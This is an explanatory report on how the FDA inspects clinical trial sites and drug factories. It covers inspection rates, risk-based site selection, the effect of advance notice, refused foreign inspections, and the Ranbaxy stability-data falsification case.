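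The FDA recently found selective recording at Eurofins, a large contract testing company, though in manufacturing tests rather than a clinical trial. The company's laboratory in Horsham, Pennsylvania, checks drugs and their ingredients for microbes. The agency's October 2026 warning letter, quoted by the trade news outlet BioSpace, centers on pour plates, which are dishes of nutrient gel where microbes from a sample grow so that analysts can count them. Eurofins acknowledged that some analysts had recorded plate results only in certain circumstances, and traced inconsistent reporting to February 2025.

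An audit trail can't reveal a count that nobody entered. An FDA inspector at Eurofins saw a microbiologist fail to record results, and also noticed cracked, dried-out plates, on which even a passing count might have been wrong. Eurofins interviewed its analysts, reviewed some of the records and concluded that the results were valid. The FDA did not accept this, because Eurofins had no photographs of the plates and had already admitted that the records were unreliable.

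Unreported results are easier to find when a machine produces them, because an inspector can compare the machine's files with the results the company used. *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes an FDA warning letter to the manufacturer Curia New York, whose laboratory records did not account for all the test results its equipment had generated.

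Inspectors of clinical trials have less chance to catch people in the act, because inspections during the review of a marketing application usually take place after the last patient visit. They can instead look for records that the clinic made for some other purpose, such as the appointment book or the readings stored in the blood pressure cuff. If the cuff stored three readings for Anna on a day when her chart has only one, Dr Brandt will have to explain why the other two are missing.

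## How many trial sites are inspected, and how are they chosen?

The FDA inspects about 1 percent of trial sites, according to the available estimates. It concentrates on trials that support a marketing application, and within those trials it favors sites that enrolled many participants or look risky for some other reason.

### The 1 percent estimate

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviews the department's agencies, including the FDA. Its 2007 report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, counted 2,856 FDA inspections that involved a visit to a trial site in fiscal years 2000 to 2005.

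To turn that count into a percentage, the office needed the total number of sites, but the FDA had no complete list of trials or sites. The office therefore estimated the total from the 15,268 applications the FDA had received to start testing a drug, biological product or medical device in people. To estimate the number of sites per trial, it drew a random sample of 150 trials from a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health. It discarded 43, mostly because they were duplicates or listed no sites, and estimated from the other 107 that a trial had 23 sites on average. Multiplying 15,268 by 23 gives about 350,000 sites, and 2,856 inspections are 0.8 percent of that.

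The 95 percent confidence interval for the average ran from 15 to 31 sites per trial, which puts the share inspected between 0.6 and 1.2 percent. That range accounts only for sampling error. The calculation treats each application as a single trial, but a sponsor can run several trials under one application, so the true share may well be lower. The registry also mainly covered serious or life-threatening diseases, whose trials may not be typical in size. The estimate is therefore rough, but the FDA probably did inspect only a small share of sites. For it to have inspected even 5 percent, the average application would have had to involve fewer than four sites.

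Three quarters of all the FDA's research inspections in those years were "surveillance" inspections, most of which looked at completed trials. When inspectors checked the data behind an application, they usually did so two to three years after the trial had ended. A check that late can still keep a drug with false data off the market, but it can't help the people who took part in the trial. The FDA replied that it regarded its review of the protocol, before a trial starts, as the most important protection for participants. (The agency now uses "surveillance" mainly for routine inspections of ethics boards.)

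### Foreign sites

Three years later, *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2010) used a better count of trial sites, taken from marketing applications. The FDA had inspected 1.2 percent of the sites for drugs and biological products approved in fiscal 2008, or 1.9 percent of sites in the United States and 0.7 percent of those abroad. The count was still incomplete because some application files were missing and some sponsors had not stated where their sites were.

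The trade publication CenterWatch reported 45 foreign inspections and 129 applications in *FDA Inspecting Few Overseas Sites* (2010). According to American Medical News (2010), those applications covered 11,227 sites for drugs and 717 for biological products, just over half of them abroad. An inspection rate of 1.2 percent means the FDA must have inspected roughly 140 sites in all, or little more than one per application. It concentrated on original applications, so some later applications to change an approved drug or add a use probably had no inspected site.

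The low foreign rate matters because 80 percent of the applications contained foreign data. More recent figures show a similar imbalance. GAO found that 28 percent of the FDA's clinical research inspections for drugs between fiscal 2012 and March 2023 were abroad. But in the recent brand-name applications for which the FDA had standardized data, about two thirds of the clinical investigators worked outside the United States.

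FDA officials told GAO that they prefer domestic sites because American trials show how a drug performs alongside the care that American patients normally receive, and because domestic inspections use limited staff more efficiently. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither is evidence that foreign data are less likely to be false. The foreign inspections are also unevenly spread, with 730 in India, 192 in Canada and 46 in China over the period. India's total is high partly because many bioequivalence studies, the small studies that support generic drugs, take place there.

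### The inspections the FDA classified in 2024

The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections across all the agency's product centers. The FDA counts each inspection in the year it received its final classification, so some took place before that fiscal year.

| Who or what the FDA inspected | Total | NAI | VAI | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |
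| Sponsors and CROs | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| Sponsor-investigators | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bioequivalence and related studies | 137 | 73 | 63 | 1 |
| Ethics boards | 86 | 78 | 6 | 2 |
| Nonclinical laboratories | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Safety reporting and risk programs for marketed drugs | 91 | 72 | 19 | 0 |

The last two rows, which total 135 inspections, do not concern trials in people. The FDA also completed 75 remote assessments that year, which it does not include in the table. None of these were of clinical investigators.

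About 2.5 percent of the clinical investigator inspections ended in an OAI. The FDA deliberately looks for risky sites, so the share of all sites with serious problems may be different. Inspectors read only some of the records, and the center can give a milder classification than the inspector recommended, so the other 97.5 percent may include sites with dishonest data.

Sponsor-investigators, the physicians who both start and run a trial, do much worse than ordinary clinical investigators. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, 12 of their 52 inspections (23 percent) ended in an OAI, compared with 43 of 2,775 (1.5 percent) for ordinary clinical investigators. One explanation is that these physicians have no outside sponsor to monitor them. But the FDA may also be more likely to inspect them after a complaint, in which case the inspected group would look worse than sponsor-investigators in general.

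People often compare the number of inspections with the number of investigators, which makes coverage look worse than it is. According to GAO, one FDA database lists more than 350,000 clinical investigators, and at 609 inspections a year the FDA would need about 575 years to inspect them all. (The 350,000 figure matches the estimated number of sites in 2000–2005 only by coincidence.) But the database goes back to the 1990s, many of the people in it took part in only one study, and most of them have nothing new to inspect.

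### Few sites, but perhaps most of the important trials

The FDA bases approval largely on a drug's pivotal trials, which are generally large, late-stage trials meant to show that the drug is safe and works. The share of these trials with at least one inspected site could be far higher than the share of sites inspected.

Suppose an application relies on two pivotal trials with 100 sites each, and the FDA inspects two sites in each trial. It has inspected 2 percent of the sites but reached 100 percent of the trials. If it had inspected four sites in one trial and none in the other, it would still have inspected 2 percent of the sites but reached only half the trials.

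GAO reports that FDA reviewers generally choose three to five clinical investigators to inspect per brand-name application. That would often be enough to include one from every pivotal trial, but GAO doesn't say how often reviewers do this.

Inspecting a trial is useful even if the inspector visits only one site. An unworkable protocol or a faulty electronic diary would probably cause trouble at every site, so a visit to any of them might reveal it. But an inspector at one clinic would see no trace of fabrication by staff at another. For local fraud, the share of sites inspected, which is low, is therefore more relevant than the share of trials with at least one inspected site.

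The share of participants is also different. Dr Brandt enrolled 40 of the 600 people in Anna's trial. If the trial has 50 sites, her clinic is 2 percent of the sites but has almost 7 percent of the participants.

### How the FDA chooses

GAO estimates that 77 percent of clinical research inspections for drugs support the review of a marketing application. For a standard brand-name application, FDA staff aim to meet within 45 days of receiving it to discuss their review plan, including which sites to inspect. They aim to finish the review and its inspections within 10 months of filing.

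One application can list hundreds of clinical investigators. Reviewers used to spend so long finding them in the files that the FDA sometimes failed to complete inspections in time to meet its review goals. Most sponsors of new brand-name drugs now submit standardized electronic data on their sites, and the agency uses a site selection tool to rank the investigators on 23 risk attributes. According to GAO, these include enrollment, the efficacy outcome, severe adverse events or deaths, and complaints. Staff at the drug center then decide which investigators to inspect.

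In Anna's trial the average site would have 12 participants, so Dr Brandt's 40 would raise her site's ranking. If her patients on the tablet also improved much more than everyone else's, it would probably rank higher still. Neither fact is evidence of wrongdoing, since she may run a large and careful clinic. But an error at a site like hers would distort the result more than the same error at a site with three patients.

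In the applications approved in 2008, before the FDA had the tool, the main reason for inspecting a particular site was its large number of participants. By that standard, Latin American sites should have been strong candidates for inspection. Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* reports an average of about 130 participants per site in Central and South America, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe.

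The FDA decides separately whether to inspect the sponsor or the CRO. The factors it considers include the study's complexity, the kind of patients enrolled, allegations of violations and the result of the last inspection. Sometimes it decides only after inspectors have found problems at the clinics. It has no formal ranking tool for bioequivalence studies, because an application usually contains only one or two. Staff instead consider the drug's risk and when the FDA last inspected the facility.

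The FDA also learns about sites through referrals. The drug center receives about 600 to 800 a year, most of them reports that ethics boards are required to file. Others come from sponsors, members of the public or whistleblowers. Staff assess whether each account is credible and calls for a for-cause inspection, giving priority to possible falsification, harm to participants and studies of vulnerable people. A referral can lead to an inspection while a trial is still running, or of a trial that never leads to a marketing application. Without a referral, a dishonest site in a trial of an abandoned drug is unlikely to be inspected.

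No law requires the FDA to inspect a minimum number of trial sites, but the agency must inspect drug factories on a schedule based on their risk. About 4,800 factories were registered with it in October 2022. Clinical investigators don't have to register, and FDA officials told GAO that a full list would not be worth the effort because there are so many investigators and they change so often. That is a reasonable objection, but without a list the FDA cannot calculate what share of trial sites it inspects.

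### About a hundred inspectors

Each year the FDA decides how many research inspections to plan based on its staffing and how many it has done in the past, not on a target such as a 50 percent chance of finding a site that fabricates data. In its 2007 reply to the inspector general, the agency said it preferred to focus on risk rather than commit to inspecting a fixed percentage of trials.

In fiscal 2023 the FDA had 102 BIMO inspectors in 109 authorized posts. Its officials told GAO that fully meeting the agency's needs would take about 220. Between fiscal 2018 and 2023 it hired 67 inspectors and lost 73. New inspectors can need up to a year of experience before they can conduct a basic domestic inspection alone, and two to three years before they can do so abroad.

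Inspector jobs are hard to fill. Inspectors spend about half their time traveling, and drug companies pay more for the same expertise. Of the 73 inspectors who left, 21 had retired.

The staff shortage has already affected inspections. From fiscal 2018 to July 2023, about 30 percent of clinical investigator inspections needed more time than the drug center had allowed, and inspectors could not complete about 6 percent of all clinical research inspections assigned to them. When there are too few staff, the FDA prioritizes inspections for marketing applications, because it has agreed to review deadlines with the industry under the user-fee system. It can postpone routine visits to ethics boards.

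### The chance of visiting a fabricating site

Suppose a trial has 100 sites, two of which are fabricating data, and the FDA picks three sites at random to inspect. The chance that it misses both bad sites is 98/100 × 97/99 × 96/98, or 94.1 percent. The chance that it visits at least one of them is therefore 5.9 percent.

Each additional inspection raises the chance of finding a dishonest clinic only slightly. With five random visits, the chance is 9.8 percent. If the FDA doubled its staff and used them to make six visits instead of three, it would be 11.7 percent. Raising it above 50 percent would take 30 visits, and reaching 95 percent would take 78. No regulator is likely to inspect 78 sites of one trial, so random inspection can't be relied on to find a few dishonest clinics.

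Risk ranking can do much better if dishonest sites tend to stand out. Suppose the tool rates 20 of the 100 sites as high-risk and staff choose three of those 20 at random.

| Where the three visits go | Chance of visiting at least one of the two bad sites |
|---|---|
| Any of the 100 sites | 5.9% |
| The high-risk 20, with both bad sites among them | 28.4% |
| The high-risk 20, with one bad site among them | 15% |
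| The high-risk 20, with neither bad site among them | 0% |

Nobody knows in advance which of the last three rows applies. If each bad site independently has a 60 percent chance of landing in the high-risk group, the overall chance of visiting one is about 17 percent, nearly three times the chance under random selection. If the ranking is worthless, each site has only a 20 percent chance of landing there, and the advantage disappears.

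So a good ranking of sites could help more than doubling the number of inspectors, but GAO gives no figures on how well the FDA's tool separates bad sites from good ones. A clinic that invents spectacular results for 80 patients should be easy to flag, while one that invents ordinary results for eight would look like any other small site. The smaller fraud would also do less harm to the trial's conclusion.

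Targeted inspections can't show how good the tool is, because they provide little information about the sites it ranks low. The FDA could find out by inspecting some low-ranked sites at random. The idea has some precedent at the agency, whose device center already had a "probability sampling" category in its inspection database in 2007. But random inspections would be expensive, because a reliable estimate would require many of them. If 2 percent of low-ranked sites were bad, inspectors would have to visit 50, on average, to find each bad one.

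If each trial has a 3 percent chance of inspection, an investigator who fabricates data in ten trials has about a 26 percent chance of being inspected at least once. But many investigators take part in only one study, so the FDA often has only one chance to inspect them.

The inspector still has to find the false records. If a sample of charts has an 86 percent chance of including a false reading, as in the earlier example of Dr Brandt's clinic, the 5.9 percent falls to about 5.1 percent, even assuming the inspector recognizes a false reading on sight.

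## Does it matter whether an inspection is announced?

The FDA normally tells a trial site that an inspector is coming, and European and British inspectorates do the same. Nobody appears to have compared announced and unannounced inspections of clinical trials, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Surprise visits to drug factories in India have caught staff falsifying records, but in a randomized trial in Danish hospitals, surveyors found no more problems when they arrived unannounced than when they gave notice.

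### How much notice a site gets

Under its December 2025 guidance on research inspections, the FDA aims to contact a site within a reasonable time before the visit, but sets no fixed number of days. The call is mainly to confirm the address and make sure the right records and people will be there. Inspectors phone American sites, and phone or email foreign ones. They may describe in general terms which records they want to see, and may wait until the opening meeting to give the reason for the visit. A site can't postpone the inspection by ignoring the message.

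Foreign sites generally get longer notice because inspectors need official clearance to enter the country. The FDA can skip the notice, in the US or abroad, if it thinks a warning might affect the inspection. An allegation that a clinic has invented patients would be an obvious reason to skip it.

In the EU, a company whose application is under review also gets advance notice of an inspection, though national inspectors can arrive unannounced. The UK's MHRA gives notice of routine inspections but may give little or none if it suspects a serious problem.

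### What a clinic could do with a week's warning

Suppose the FDA calls Dr Brandt a week before an inspection. The trial ended two years ago, her coordinator has changed jobs, and the charts are in a warehouse. A week gives her time to retrieve the charts, ask the coordinator to come in for an interview, and have the CRO set up access to the database. If the inspector came unannounced, there might be no records to read and nobody to explain them. The FDA has about a hundred research inspectors for the whole world, so it can't spare them for many wasted trips.

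The need for interpreters is another reason to plan ahead. In its foreign factory inspections, the FDA has relied on translators provided by the company being inspected, and GAO reports that inspectors doubted the accuracy of some of what they were told. An agency that wants its own interpreter has to book one, but it can do so without telling the site.

But a week is also long enough to rewrite a chart. If Anna's chart is on paper, somebody could replace the page that has 141 with one that has 131, to match the sponsor's table. Staff could also add missing signatures to consent forms and backdate them, or throw away worksheets that don't match the reported data.

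Electronic charts make altering a record riskier. An audit trail would show that someone changed the reading three days before the inspection, which would look much worse than the original mismatch. So advance notice probably does the least harm where staff can't alter records without leaving a trace.

Surprise may also be less useful in trials than in factories, because most trial inspectors arrive after the work is finished. A sponsor that has just filed an application also knows that inspectors may come soon, and anyone who wanted to tidy the files has already had plenty of time. On the other hand, the FDA inspects only about 1 percent of sites, so a dishonest investigator may not bother to tidy anything until the agency calls to announce an inspection.

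### Surprise visits to Indian factories

American drug factories have long had to expect inspectors at any time, but foreign ones were often warned. GAO testified that the FDA announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead. Staff in the FDA's China and India offices made some unannounced visits, but they took part in only 27 percent of inspections in China and 10 percent in India.

The FDA had already tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban, in an article quoted by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2019), describes how Altaf Lal, who took over the agency's India office in 2013, proposed doing every inspection in the country this way. The agency approved a pilot by December. In January 2014 it planned a surprise inspection of a plant in northern India for a Monday. Two inspectors feared the plant had found out, so they went on the Sunday instead,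 expecting the quality control laboratory to be quiet.

According to Eban, the inspectors saw dozens of workers backdating documents and found a notebook listing records that still had to be fabricated. She also reports that the share of inspections that received the FDA's most serious classification, OAI, rose by almost 60 percent under the pilot, which the FDA ended in 2015.

The Sunday visit is strong evidence that people at that one plant were using the time before an inspection to falsify records. It also suggests that word of an "unannounced" inspection can leak. The 60 percent figure is much weaker evidence. Lal's proposal covered all inspections in India, so no Indian plants still got the usual notice for comparison. The FDA was also becoming more suspicious of Indian manufacturers' data at the time, and inspectors who look harder for falsified records will find more of them with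 or without a warning.

A host government may leak news of an inspection, or complain if it isn't told. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that Indian officials accused the FDA of breaking a February 2014 agreement to let Indian inspectors observe its factory inspections. The FDA denied this and said it was still working out how to include them. FDAnews reported in 2022 that the agency had avoided surprise visits abroad partly because transport in remote areas was unreliable and inspectors needed escorts in restricted economic zones.

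By then Congress had told the FDA to run a new pilot, and the agency planned it more carefully. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections based on a statistical model. The first phase began in India in March 2022, but COVID-19 restrictions delayed the work in China. GAO, which had recommended a better design, was satisfied with the evaluation plan the FDA gave it in October 2023. In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim findings, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

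A different FDA pilot suggests that contacting a company early may help. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* reports that when the agency obtained records before a visit, its inspectors found more problems, although the inspections were no quicker. Inspectors who have read the files presumably know better where to look. But requesting the files also warns the company, so the FDA has to weigh preparing its inspectors against giving the site time to prepare.

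### A randomized trial in Danish hospitals

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) is the best-controlled comparison. It studied hospital accreditation, in which surveyors check whether a hospital meets national quality standards. The researchers invited all of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. They also randomized the nine surveyors into teams, so that the strictest surveyors wouldn't all end up in one group.

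The surveyors checked 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable measurements. The rate of non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. If notice lets hospitals hide problems, the rate should have been higher in that group. The data are compatible with no effect, or with unannounced surveys finding slightly more problems, but not many more. The results were similar for the standards most critical to patient safety.

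This is good evidence about accreditation surveys in Denmark but a poor guide to fraud. Many of the failings that surveyors look for would still be there after a warning, because a hospital can't install a new medication system in a week, whereas a clinic hiding fraud can replace a page in a chart in a few minutes. The hospitals had also volunteered, and those in the unannounced group presumably knew that surveyors would come, but not on which day.

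The factory and hospital findings are therefore compatible. A warning may matter little for problems that are slow to fix, but a lot for records that someone is willing to falsify. For clinical trials, that would mean announcing most inspections and inspecting without notice only at sites where the FDA already suspects fabrication. The FDA's rules allow this, but the agency has to identify the suspicious sites in advance.

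### The 2025 expansion

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories that produce food, medicines and other medical products for Americans. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice a double standard, since foreign companies got advance notice and American manufacturers didn't. The agency also planned to clarify when inspectors should refuse hotels and transport arranged by industry, since a company that arranges an inspector's travel knows when the inspector will arrive.

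The FDA stated that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign sites had advance warning. This figure can't show the effect of notice, because foreign factories may have more problems or the agency may choose riskier ones to visit. If anything, it suggests that many companies fail even with weeks to prepare. The announcement gave no results from the pilot that the new policy was supposed to build on.

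The FDA made 87 percent of its inspections in India without notice in the latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent the year before, according to an FDA official cited in News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*.

The announcement did not cover clinical trial sites. Seven months later, the FDA's guidance on research inspections still described advance notice as the agency's general practice at home and abroad. The double standard Makary described doesn't really exist for trials, because American clinics normally get notice too. Still, Hogan Lovells' *FDA clinical trials in 2026*, a law firm's advice to companies, cites the expansion as a reason for sponsors and foreign trial sites to keep their records in order. That is sensible advice, since the FDA has always been free to inspect trial sites unannounced.

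### Why a remote assessment is not an inspection

When the FDA paused most routine visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, it began assessing research sites by video and by reading records remotely. It completed 140 of these remote regulatory assessments in fiscal 2021, including 35 of clinical investigators. In fiscal 2024 it completed 75, none of them of clinical investigators. Of those 75, 48 covered the laboratory side of bioequivalence studies, where much of the evidence is instrument files that an assessor can read from anywhere.

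The FDA describes these assessments as useful for reviewing applications but "not equivalent to an on-site inspection". An inspection generally means FDA staff physically enter the site. The distinction is partly legal and partly practical. On a video call, the clinic decides where to point the camera and which files to open. FDA staff can't notice a box of discarded worksheets in the corner, or ask the nurse a question while Dr Brandt is out of the room. A remote assessment also can't be a surprise, because the site has to send the files or switch on the camera.

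The agency describes the assessments as voluntary, but it can also demand records without a visit, and has done so with factories. *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* (RAPS) describes warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that refused the agency's requests for records. *FDA declines to clarify on-site access restrictions in BiMo final* (McCarty, 2025) reports that a trade association for device makers asked the FDA to address the hazards of giving assessors electronic access, and that the FDA made no concession in the final guidance.

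### When a site won't let the inspector in

Whether an inspection is announced matters only if the site lets the inspector in. In the FDA's September 2026 editorial *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, four senior officials complained that foreign trial sites are harder and more expensive to inspect than American ones, especially without notice. Some sites had refused entry outright. *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* (The FDA Group, 2026) reports that others would admit inspectors only if the FDA signed agreements that limited the inspection or endorsed political principles unrelated to it. The officials wrote that the agency will not sign such agreements.

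The editorial created no new rule. Since 2008, as Bollyky (2026) told a congressional committee, the FDA has accepted data from foreign trials conducted outside its own authorization system only if the trials followed GCP and the agency can validate the data on site when it considers that necessary. The FDA may therefore reject a sponsor's data because it can't check them, even if nobody has found a false number. This is sensible, because if refusing entry protected the data, the sites with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse. But the rule permits rejection without requiring it, so its effect depends on how often the FDA rejects data.

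The officials named no country and denied making a geopolitical statement or protecting American industry. But the wider argument is about China, which by 2020 had overtaken the United States in trials registered each year. *Some clinical trials in China under US congressional scrutiny* (Serebrov, 2026) reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation in July 2026 into trials that involve American companies and take place at Chinese military hospitals or in the Xinjiang region. After three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese clinical data unless the agency had recently inspected the site, according to BioSpace. In November 2026 the committee, known as the Select Committee on the CCP (Chinese Communist Party), publicized a case of refused entry in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial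 Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*.

China allows some foreign inspections. Before approving the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025, the FDA inspected three investigators in a trial that took place entirely in China, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The firm warns that political friction could make access harder.

A physician who runs trials opposes a broad ban in BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, arguing that American companies depend on China too heavily to withdraw quickly. The physician would rather have the FDA fix specific problems, including gaps in inspection, and make it easier to start early trials in the United States.

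At past inspection rates, the lawmakers' demand would come close to a ban. GAO counted 46 clinical research inspections in China between fiscal 2012 and March 2023, or about four a year. The FDA told BioSpace that it has added research inspectors at its China office, and it plans to inspect more early-stage trials abroad. But unless the number of inspections grows many times over, most Chinese sites would fail the lawmakers' test simply because no inspector had visited them.

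## What did Ranbaxy falsify, and how was it found out?

Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave the FDA false dates for tests of its drugs' shelf life. Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to this and other crimes in 2013. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, also alleged that the company had fabricated bioequivalence data, which come from studies in people, but no court ruled on that. The FDA had cleared one of Ranbaxy's factories in December 2004 and found the problems there in 2006, after Thakur told it where to look.

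Some parts of the story are much better established than others. Ranbaxy admitted the facts behind its guilty plea, but not the further findings of the FDA and the Justice Department. Thakur's lawsuit ended in a settlement. Much of the inside story comes from the journalist Katherine Eban, whose *Dirty medicine* (2013) drew on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with over a dozen current and former employees. Ranbaxy declined her interview requests.

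### Thakur's review

In August 2004 Thakur managed research information and projects at Ranbaxy's headquarters near New Delhi. His boss, Rajinder Kumar, had just learned that the World Health Organization (WHO) had found identical results for different patients at a contract laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. (The laboratory says it carried out the studies as required.) According to Eban, another executive told Kumar that the problem went beyond that laboratory, and Kumar asked Thakur to check the company's whole portfolio.

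Thakur divided Ranbaxy's markets among his project managers and had them check the company's internal data against what it had told regulators in each market. An FDA inspector similarly compares a clinic's charts with a sponsor's tables, but Thakur's staff could also question their colleagues. Within ten days they had enough for a preliminary report. According to the report, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of its 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000.

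That figure is a poor guide to Ranbaxy's American applications. Thakur says a company official told him that Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest. The official disputes Thakur's account of their conversation.

In late 2004 Kumar presented the findings to five members of the board's scientific committee, including the chief executive. He said in his slides that some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries were fabricated. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators. He resigned within two days and later said that the board and senior managers had not supported him. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of misusing his office computer, which he denied.

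### The tip and the inspection

In August 2005 Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in several countries and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an agency official arranged a conference call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. When Thakur objected, the official said the approval predated his contact with the agency and only proof of fraud could reverse it. The FDA was reasonable not to withdraw a drug on one person's word, but it then needed to check his claims quickly.

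In October the official's division asked for urgent inspections. It advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they requested them, because the informant had said Ranbaxy fabricated documents overnight. The FDA nevertheless gave the company almost three months' notice, as was standard for foreign inspections. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the factories in Paonta Sahib and Dewas to produce documents for the inspectors.

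The inspectors reached Paonta Sahib on 20 February 2006 and stayed five days. They found hundreds of drug samples in refrigerators that should have held none, according to the test plans Ranbaxy had given the FDA. The company had three months to prepare for the visit but had not hidden these samples. Staff may have hidden other things, but in this case the company's advance notice seems to have mattered less than the inspectors' knowledge of where to look.

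In June the FDA sent a warning letter and stopped considering new applications for drugs made at the site, but drugs already on the market stayed on sale.

### What was wrong with the stability tests

A stability test measures how long a drug keeps. The laboratory stores samples in a chamber at a fixed temperature and humidity, takes some out at set times, such as 3, 6 and 9 months, and measures their quality. The results help set the drug's expiration date.

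At Paonta Sahib, staff took samples out of the chamber and kept them in a refrigerator until testing. Ranbaxy's records did not clearly show how long the 67 samples on one list had spent there, so it estimated between 2 and 201 days. Ranbaxy had also reported false test dates. Staff ran some tests months later than stated, and ran tests that should have been months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other.

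Suppose a tablet loses one percentage point of its active ingredient each month in the chamber. Proper tests at 3, 6 and 9 months would find 97, 94 and 91 percent. If all three samples stay in the chamber and the laboratory tests them together at nine months, all three will show 91. If staff move each sample to a refrigerator on time and the cold stops it from degrading, late tests could still give 97, 94 and 91. But if the laboratory refrigerates a sample after three months and reports it as the nine-month sample, it will show 97 instead of 91, and the tablet will seem more stable than it is. Without a proper log, nobody could tell which of these had happened.

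In August 2006 Ranbaxy sent the FDA corrected dates for several drugs, but it kept submitting the false dates for two of them in annual reports. This is harder to explain innocently than the full refrigerators, which might have resulted from a laboratory falling behind schedule.

Ranbaxy and a consultant checked the data further and reported to the FDA in July 2007. The FDA set out the results in a February 2009 letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive. Of the refrigerated samples, 129 belonged to studies that were still running. All 171 test reports on them had wrong dates, and staff had miscopied test values from the raw data 122 times. An audit of 15 approved drug applications found another 1,676 errors.

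Ranbaxy also found in its check that all 129 samples met their specifications, so a false date did not necessarily mean that the drug was substandard. But in one pending application, a false entry had concealed a failed test. The original data showed an impurity within its limit, and the corrected data showed it over the limit.

Ranbaxy's corrections were also unreliable. The company submitted two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and they disagreed on some test dates and results. Only one set mentioned the refrigerator. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set, but their signatures didn't make the reports reliable.

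In March 2008 inspectors found a simpler fraud at Batamandi, a unit of the Paonta Sahib site. Test batch records had the signatures or initials of employees who were not in the building on the dates shown. The batch records alone would not have revealed this, so the inspectors presumably compared them with some other record of who was at work.

### Search, lawsuit and sanctions

On 14 February 2007 federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in New Jersey. On 13 April Thakur sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. He told Eban that he had not known what a whistleblower was until shortly before then. If so, he can't have gone to the FDA in 2005 for the reward, although he had a large financial stake in the allegations he made in court.

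On 16 September 2008 the FDA blocked imports from Dewas, Paonta Sahib and Batamandi. According to Rediff, an Indian news site, the ban covered 30 generic drugs. Eban reports that the FDA had approved 11 of them after Thakur first contacted it, and that it did not recall the banned drugs from American pharmacies. In 2009 the agency said it had no evidence that the drugs failed its quality specifications. But it had tested samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of the acne drug isotretinoin, and Eban writes that they degraded well before their expiration date. Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method.

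In February 2009 the FDA applied its Application Integrity Policy to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib site. This meant the FDA would ordinarily stop reviewing applications containing the site's data until it had checked whether the data were true.

In January 2012, the Justice Department filed in court a consent decree that Ranbaxy had already agreed to. The department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* states that the company had backdated tests and submitted test data for which no samples existed. Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

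The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) required Ranbaxy to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States to audit every application before submission. The audits had to include an audit trail the FDA could read electronically. The head of the office could block any application, and had to tell the FDA within five days of recommending that the company discipline an employee or withdraw an application. Ranbaxy also had to hire an outside expert with no other ties to the company, withdraw every application containing data from Batamandi, and never apply for those drugs again.

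These terms gave people inside the company the power to stop false data, and gave the FDA a way to find out when they tried to. The terms did not fix everything at once. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* records that in September 2013 the agency stopped another Ranbaxy factory, at Mohali, from making drugs for the American market.

### The guilty plea and the $500 million

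On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three under the drug law and four for making false statements. The table is based on Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, a news account of the Justice Department's announcement, and Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), a law firm's analysis.

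| Charge | Drugs | What the company admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Selling adulterated drugs (one count) | Sotret; gabapentin, for epilepsy and nerve pain; ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic | It shipped batches made at Paonta Sahib in 2005 and 2006 in breach of manufacturing rules |
| Failing to file required reports (two counts) | Sotret and gabapentin | It did not tell the FDA in time that batches had failed tests, and kept distributing one failed batch of Sotret for 13 months |
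| False statements (four counts) | Cefaclor, cefadroxil, amoxicillin, and amoxicillin with clavulanate, all antibiotics | It gave false dates for stability tests at Dewas in annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007 |

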